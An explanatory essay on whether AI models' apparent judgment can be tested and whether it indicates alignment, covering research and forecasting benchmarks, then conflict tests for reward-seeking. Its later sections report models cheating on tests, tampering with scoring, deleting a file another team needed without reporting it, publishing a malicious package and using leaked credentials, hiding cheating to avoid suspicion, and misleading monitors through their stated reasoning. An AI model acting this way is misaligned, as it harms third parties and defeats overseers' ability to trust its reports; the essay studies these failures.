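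Since December 2025, the best models have become much faster at reaching a good result, with their compute multiplier doubling about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts have improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

### Is this taste or optimisation?

TasteVal rewards the Researcher only for improving a score, but it can still test taste as well as optimisation, because a fixed goal doesn't remove the need for judgment. The Researcher has 40 hours of computing and has to choose among far more experiments than it can run in that time. Similarly, chess players all want checkmate, but they need judgment to choose among moves they cannot fully analyse.

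The objection is stronger if taste includes deciding what is worth pursuing. Jaffe and Sherburn include choosing problems in their definition of research taste, but acknowledge that TasteVal doesn't test it. They also say they deliberately made the tasks easy to verify. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, whereas researchers outside the benchmark may spend months finding out whether they measured the right thing.

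Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the metric on four tasks to see how much the models relied on it. The models got a general description of the goal but no scores as they worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts who set the standard had seen the metric, and their performance might have dropped as much without it.

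The models also didn't need to invent much. Another model examined 540 of their final submissions and found none with a major component new to the literature. Most of the stronger submissions combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Of these, 20 percent tuned an existing recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent modified a known part. This may reflect the short time available more than a lack of originality. Either way, TasteVal provides little evidence about whether a model would recognise a new and promising direction.

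The experts were still better at deciding which results to believe. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later dismissed any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to luck.

In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. The models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation would allow. This test is closer to what people usually mean by a researcher's instinct, because the model has to predict how an experiment will turn out before anyone runs it.

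### Forecasts about the world

Forecasting has the longest public record of giving models and skilled people the same kind of test against real outcomes. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, holds tournaments on questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In its spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI bots gave probabilities for the same 99 questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It chose the ten bots by their scores on other questions to avoid selecting bots that had merely been lucky on these 99.

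*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, has the latest results. It gives the bot team's average score against the professionals for each tournament. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
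| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points could easily be chance (p = .94), but that doesn't prove the best bots matched the professionals. The spring result was compatible with anything from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot in the summer. Only the best bots came close to the professionals, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so someone who picks a forecasting bot without looking at its record may get much worse advice.

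A second benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions often concern one-off events.

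However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how superforecasters would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also concedes that the estimate grows less reliable over time. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because both teams answer the same questions in the same season.

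ForecastBench also shows why outcome tests need to compare forecasters with a simple alternative. Some questions come with the current market price, and anyone can score well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the price they were given. No entry demonstrably beat the price after a correction for the number of comparisons, not even Cassi's system or the superforecasters. A good score on these questions may therefore reflect the market's judgment more than the forecaster's.

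Good forecasts may not depend much on taste. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks they are close, though he has begun working with an AI forecasting company since his earlier assessment. He still considers their judgment generally worse than people's, but he thinks hard-to-quantify judgment matters less than he used to believe, because people often use it in place of analysis they have no time to do. A model can do that kind of analysis, such as reading election returns in Amharic and working out how often similar events have happened. If he is right, a good forecasting record shows that a model's answers deserve weight, but not that the model has the kind of intuition people credit it with.

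### Outcomes that come late, never or not at all

The Forecasting Research Institute used near-term questions to score a 2022 tournament on long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, because the long-term outcomes are not yet known. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in those subjects. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These results give no reason to prefer either group's forecasts where they disagree about the rest of the century.

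Acting on a judgment can prevent the outcome that would have tested it. If a model predicts that a bridge is about to fail and engineers close it, nobody learns whether it would have fallen. Engineers could inspect the bridge for cracks, but they would then be judging the prediction by the reasons for it rather than by the outcome.

Other questions depend on values. An outcome test can show whether a new road shortens journeys by ten minutes, as predicted, but not whether the time saved is worth demolishing thirty homes, because people who agree on every consequence may still disagree about that.

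Outcome tests also usually start after somebody has chosen the question, so they can miss the harm an adviser does by answering the wrong questions well. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes trials in which models wrote forecasting questions that relied on nonexistent data or missed the political context that would have made them useful. This account comes from a competitor and gives no figures. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of question, since the Researcher receives a problem that has already been chosen.

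### From quick feedback to slow

People who trust a model on slow questions usually do so because it has done well on quick ones. Human professionals often have fractionated expertise, meaning they are skilled at only part of their work, which is a reason for caution. A bad record on quick tasks is stronger evidence than a good one. A model that can't choose sensible experiments when it gets a score within minutes probably won't choose well when the answer takes five years. But a model that does well on quick tasks may have succeeded by making many small corrections, which a slow task doesn't allow.

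In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models without feedback from the metric. Both did worse, but Opus 5.0 remained far ahead of Opus 4.5. With only two models and four tasks, this is just a hint that quick tests can help people choose between models. The drop in both models' results suggests that such tests exaggerate how well the chosen model will do.

How far the skill carries over probably depends on how similar the two settings are. *Research is exploration*, a forum comment, argues that research taste comes from experience of experiments, including other people's, and loses value as a field moves into new territory. On that view, a model that chooses training data well for a small language model may also do so for a slightly larger one. There is less reason to trust its judgment about which field of research will matter in 2040, because it has seen no comparable results.

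Developers could also weaken the connection by training a model on thousands of outcomes that arrive within an hour, which they cannot do with outcomes that take ten years. The model's scores on quick tasks may then rise much faster than its judgment on slow ones, and a benchmark that once indicated judgment on both would mainly indicate judgment on quick tasks.

ForecastBench includes questions that resolve in anything from a week to ten years, so forecasters can test over time whether accuracy on short-term questions predicts accuracy on long-term ones. If the systems that lead on one-week questions also lead on one-year questions, that would be a reason to give some weight to their ten-year forecasts before those resolve. So far, most of the resolved questions have short horizons.

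In the meantime, people can ask for predictions that can be checked early. Before starting a five-year project, a laboratory could ask the model what the first month of experiments will show and which result should make the team stop. Wrong predictions would be a good reason to doubt its advice about the rest of the project. Correct ones would offer some reassurance, provided the model is still trying to give good advice when nobody will check its answers.

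## Is good judgment evidence of alignment, and how could alignment be tested?

Users who admire a model's judgment often come to trust its aims as well. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The model seems to judge well.
2. What seems to be good judgment is good judgment.
3. Whoever judges well has good aims.
4. So the model has good aims, which for a model means that it is aligned.

Users can truthfully report that a model seems to judge well, but fluent writing or training on approval can create that impression even if the model judges badly. In some fields, outcome tests can show whether its judgment is good. Even if a model passes them, we can conclude that it is aligned only if models that judge well also have good aims.

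### Practical wisdom and cleverness

Aristotle thought that one kind of good judgment, practical wisdom, requires being good. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguished it from cleverness, the ability to find and carry out the means to any goal. Practical wisdom includes this ability but directs it at good ends. He also thought that bad character distorts how people see what is worth pursuing.

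If "judges well" means "has practical wisdom", then a model that judges well has good aims by definition. But a user can't establish that a model has practical wisdom by watching it choose sound database plans, since a model that was only clever would choose them too. An accountant needs sound judgment both to keep a company's books and to embezzle from the company without getting caught. The argument from good judgment to good aims sounds convincing because "good judgment" can mean either cleverness or practical wisdom, so the user observes cleverness and infers good aims as if they had observed practical wisdom.

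The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is close to Aristotle's cleverness. Aristotle could therefore agree that a very clever agent might have terrible goals, though he would not call it wise.

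Bostrom's thesis is about whether skill and bad aims can occur together, not how often they do in practice. Developers train models for both skill and good conduct, so the two might usually go together in the models people use. If Aristotle is right that bad aims distort judgment, a misaligned model should eventually make choices that a careful observer would find odd.

### Could a model fake a long record of good conduct?

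A defender of the inference from good judgment to alignment can argue that consistently good conduct in many varied situations is hard to fake, even though one good choice proves little. People judge one another's character in much the same way. Suppose a misaligned model has a 2 percent chance of revealing its misalignment in each situation, independently of the others. Its chance of showing no sign of misalignment in 200 situations is 0.98^200, or about 1.8 percent. If an aligned model never shows such a sign, someone who began with even odds would be about 98 percent sure, after seeing a clean record in all 200, that the model is aligned.

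The calculation depends on the slips being independent. If a model misbehaves only when it predicts it won't be caught, and the user checks all 200 situations, it may not slip in any of them, and the clean record would be no evidence of alignment. The situations have to vary in what the model could gain and whether anyone is watching, as well as in subject matter.

An AI's conduct can also depend on conditions that users would not think to vary. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, built on six leading models, that could cheat on a task to pass an automatic check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent of those who saw a cheat accepted cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour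 cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A long and honest record of solo work would have been a poor guide to how these agents behaved in a team.

### What a good record can rule out

Suppose a user starts by giving equal odds to three explanations for a model's apparent good judgment: it judges well and is aligned, it judges well but is misaligned, or it only writes fluently. A skilled model makes a good impression 90 percent of the time, aligned or not, and a merely fluent one does so 60 percent of the time. A skilled model of either kind passes an outcome test 80 percent of the time, and a merely fluent one 10 percent. (The figures are invented.)

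| Explanation | At the start | After a good impression | After also passing an outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges well and is aligned | 33.3% | 37.5% | 48% |
| Judges well but is misaligned | 33.3% | 37.5% | 48% |
| Only writes fluently | 33.3% | 25% | 4% |

To get each new column, the user multiplies each old probability by the chance of the new evidence under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. For example, the good impression gives 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3 for each of the two kinds of skilled model and 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2 for the fluent one. These add up to 0.8, so the fluent model's share is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 percent.

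The probability that the model is aligned rises from 33 to 48 percent only because the good results nearly rule out fluency. They don't help the user tell whether a skilled model is aligned, and more tests of the same kind would just bring each of the two remaining explanations closer to 50 percent.

Outcome tests would help a little if misaligned models did slightly worse on them. If an aligned model passed 80 percent of the time and a misaligned model 70 percent, ten independent passes would make alignment nearly four times as likely as skilled misalignment.

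But a misaligned model may do better on a test by cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited how they solved them. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some had looked up published solutions or read the answer files. Anyone who saw only the passes would have overrated the models' skill, and might have preferred a model that cheated to one that tried honestly and failed.

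### Making approval and intention conflict

Researchers can distinguish an aligned model from a skilled but misaligned one only in situations where the two would act differently. A conflict test creates such a situation by making the action that pleases the evaluator different from the one the developer or user intended.

Suppose the user in the example then runs a conflict test, and an aligned model does what was intended 95 percent of the time, a skilled but misaligned one 30 percent, and a merely fluent one 50 percent. A pass raises the probability that the model is aligned from 48 to 74 percent, and a failure lowers it to 6 percent. The user would learn more about alignment from one conflict test than from any number of the outcome tests in the table.

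Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built such tests at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studies reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. A reward-seeking model and an aligned one can behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

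The researchers trained a belief about the grader's preference into the model with thousands of made-up memos, articles and academic papers, because a model might not believe a preference stated in the prompt, or might recognise the prompt as a test. One copy of a model was taught, for instance, that the grader favours one style of code and users favour another. A second copy was taught the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

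Teaching the model only about the grader would not have been enough, because a model that learns the grader likes a certain style might infer that users like it too and adopt it to please them. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early experiments, so the documents described two parties who wanted opposite things.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the opposite.

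| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. But someone who saw only the copies that believed the grader rewards honesty would have trusted the late version more, because it broke its promise less often. Before it read any documents, the late version broke the promise nearly 87 percent of the time, so the main effect came from the documents about a grader who rewards honesty, which made it behave better.

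A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions also sided with the grader more often on harmless style choices. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

There is good reason to think the method measures something real. Højmark and colleagues tried it on an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one question of style, the model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training. The method was less reliable with a model that the team had trained to please users; that model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

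The results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and none of the o3 versions tested was the one OpenAI released. They are evidence that training for capability can make a model more reward-seeking, but they don't show how common this is in the models people use. A finding of no reward-seeking would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably.

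### How often agents cheat

Other conflict tests give an agent an ordinary job and a chance to cheat at it. The security company Gray Swan runs 25 such scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, and reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, so a user who checked only the free space would have been satisfied.

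| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All of these models are skilled, but their cheating rates differ widely, which suggests that conduct depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than the best human experts in TasteVal, yet it cheated in 4.1 percent of runs. The interval for that rate is wide, from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences in the table may mean nothing.

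Even a low rate of cheating matters if people delegate a lot of work. If tasks are independent, an agent that cheats 4.1 percent of the time would have an 88 percent chance of cheating at least once in 50 equally tempting tasks, and at 0.8 percent the chance would be 33 percent. Most real tasks are probably less tempting than ones designed to test for cheating.

These tests also miss any cheating that the evaluators don't detect. NIST, the US standards agency, searched transcripts for cheating and warns that its rates include only the cases its tool detected. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) partly avoids this problem by building particular ways to cheat into the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, though an agent may still invent a cheat that nobody planted.

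Gray Swan's tests don't show why a model behaved honestly. It may have been pursuing what the user wanted, or it may have learned in training that evaluators penalise these particular cheats. Højmark and colleagues' method is better suited to distinguishing these explanations because it changes what the model believes about the evaluator.

### Models that explained away the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were in cybersecurity exercises that required them to find information hidden on a fictional company's machines. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

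Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. To reach its target, it created an account on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies scanning new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

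In its first account, in July, Anthropic assumed the model was sincere when it called the internet a simulation. For the later assessment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence the model had encountered. The copies judged 79 percent of it to be from real systems. During the exercise itself, the model had clearly said that evidence came from a real system in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions.

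Anthropic then replayed the exercise from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said that its target might be real in about 88 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent without the added signs. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays with or without these signs. It abandoned its original way of publishing the package only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

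This gives some support to Aristotle's view that aims affect perception. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence for what it was, but misread it when an accurate reading would have meant giving up on its task. Users would rarely notice such a bias, because in most work reading the evidence accurately helps to finish the task.

A single good decision can be misleading. Another model in the assessment, an internal research model, broke into an outside system, recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed the exercise from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Someone who read only the original transcript might well have credited the model with a conscience.

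A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its failure was therefore at least partly a misunderstanding, although the model was reckless not to check. Researchers running a conflict test can mistake this kind of error for bad aims unless they also vary how clear people's intentions are to the model.

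### The version that employees preferred

Anthropic's assessment also reports that the company trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that employees found much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between past training runs. The other version's training included exercises in keeping to boundaries, such as impossible tasks in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The released version's training left out these exercises and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

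Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake. It later trained another version with more of them and compared it with the released model on 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8.

The employees may have been right that the released version was more usable. A model that asks fewer questions and keeps trying when a task looks impossible can seem to have better judgment, and in most work it may be more useful. In the cybersecurity exercises, that persistence caused harm. As with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model was released partly because people liked it, when formal tests had given no clear warning.

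### When a model recognises the test

A conflict test works only if a misaligned model fails to detect that the intended behaviour will also please the evaluator. In the worked example, suppose the misaligned model detects the test and passes it 95 percent of the time, as the aligned model does. After a pass, the aligned and misaligned explanations each have a probability of 49 percent, so the user has learned almost nothing about alignment.

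Models sometimes reason this way. Højmark and colleagues quote one that decided to follow users' preferences because graders would reward this. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between users and a grader as a test, and wrote its code the way users wanted. The researchers meant their training documents to avoid this problem, but they doubt the method will keep working if future models can tell that someone has implanted a belief.

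A model can also hide its cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online.

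Recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved better if they had believed real people were at risk. But a model that acts recklessly whenever it thinks it is in a simulation is dangerous if it can be wrong about that.

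Conflict tests cover only the conflicts that researchers have thought of. Anthropic's pre-release checks had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who look only for reward-seeking will miss similar motives that are at least as plausible. For example, a model that cared about staying in use might side with users against a grader because users decide which model to keep. It would pass a test for reward-seeking, though its aims would differ from the ones its developer intended.

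A model's stated reasons can mislead automated evaluators too. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which checks transcripts for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's behaviour and explanations can both mislead, its internal activity may provide another kind of evidence. Researchers can look for patterns that usually accompany a particular idea, such as the idea that a grader is present. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that patterns associated with a grader appeared in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

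This could show whether a model passed a conflict test because it recognised the test. A researcher could then discount the result, or suppress the pattern and see whether the model still behaves well. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic has tried something similar in Claude Fable 5. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its scores in training. This is better evidence than finding the pattern alone, because it shows that the pattern affected the model's behaviour.

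Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity during the PyPI incident, using a tool that translates the activity into written descriptions. The model's text described its environment as simulated at 234 points in the exercise. At 44 of these points (19 percent), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the model's surrounding text did. This could mean that the model had internally identified the environment as real while writing that it was simulated. But the tool's descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and Anthropic considers the evidence weak and inconclusive on its own.

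An aligned model may also notice that it is being tested and behave just as it would have otherwise, so noticing a test doesn't show that a model has bad aims. To detect misaligned aims directly, researchers would need to know what they look like inside a model, and one way to learn this is to study models deliberately trained to have them. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on such models, but they warn that brief training probably creates shallow habits rather than deep preferences. A detector that works on these models might therefore miss aims that a model developed over a long training run.

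Developers could also ruin a good detector by training models against it, just as testers' unease would stop being a useful warning if developers used it as a reward signal.
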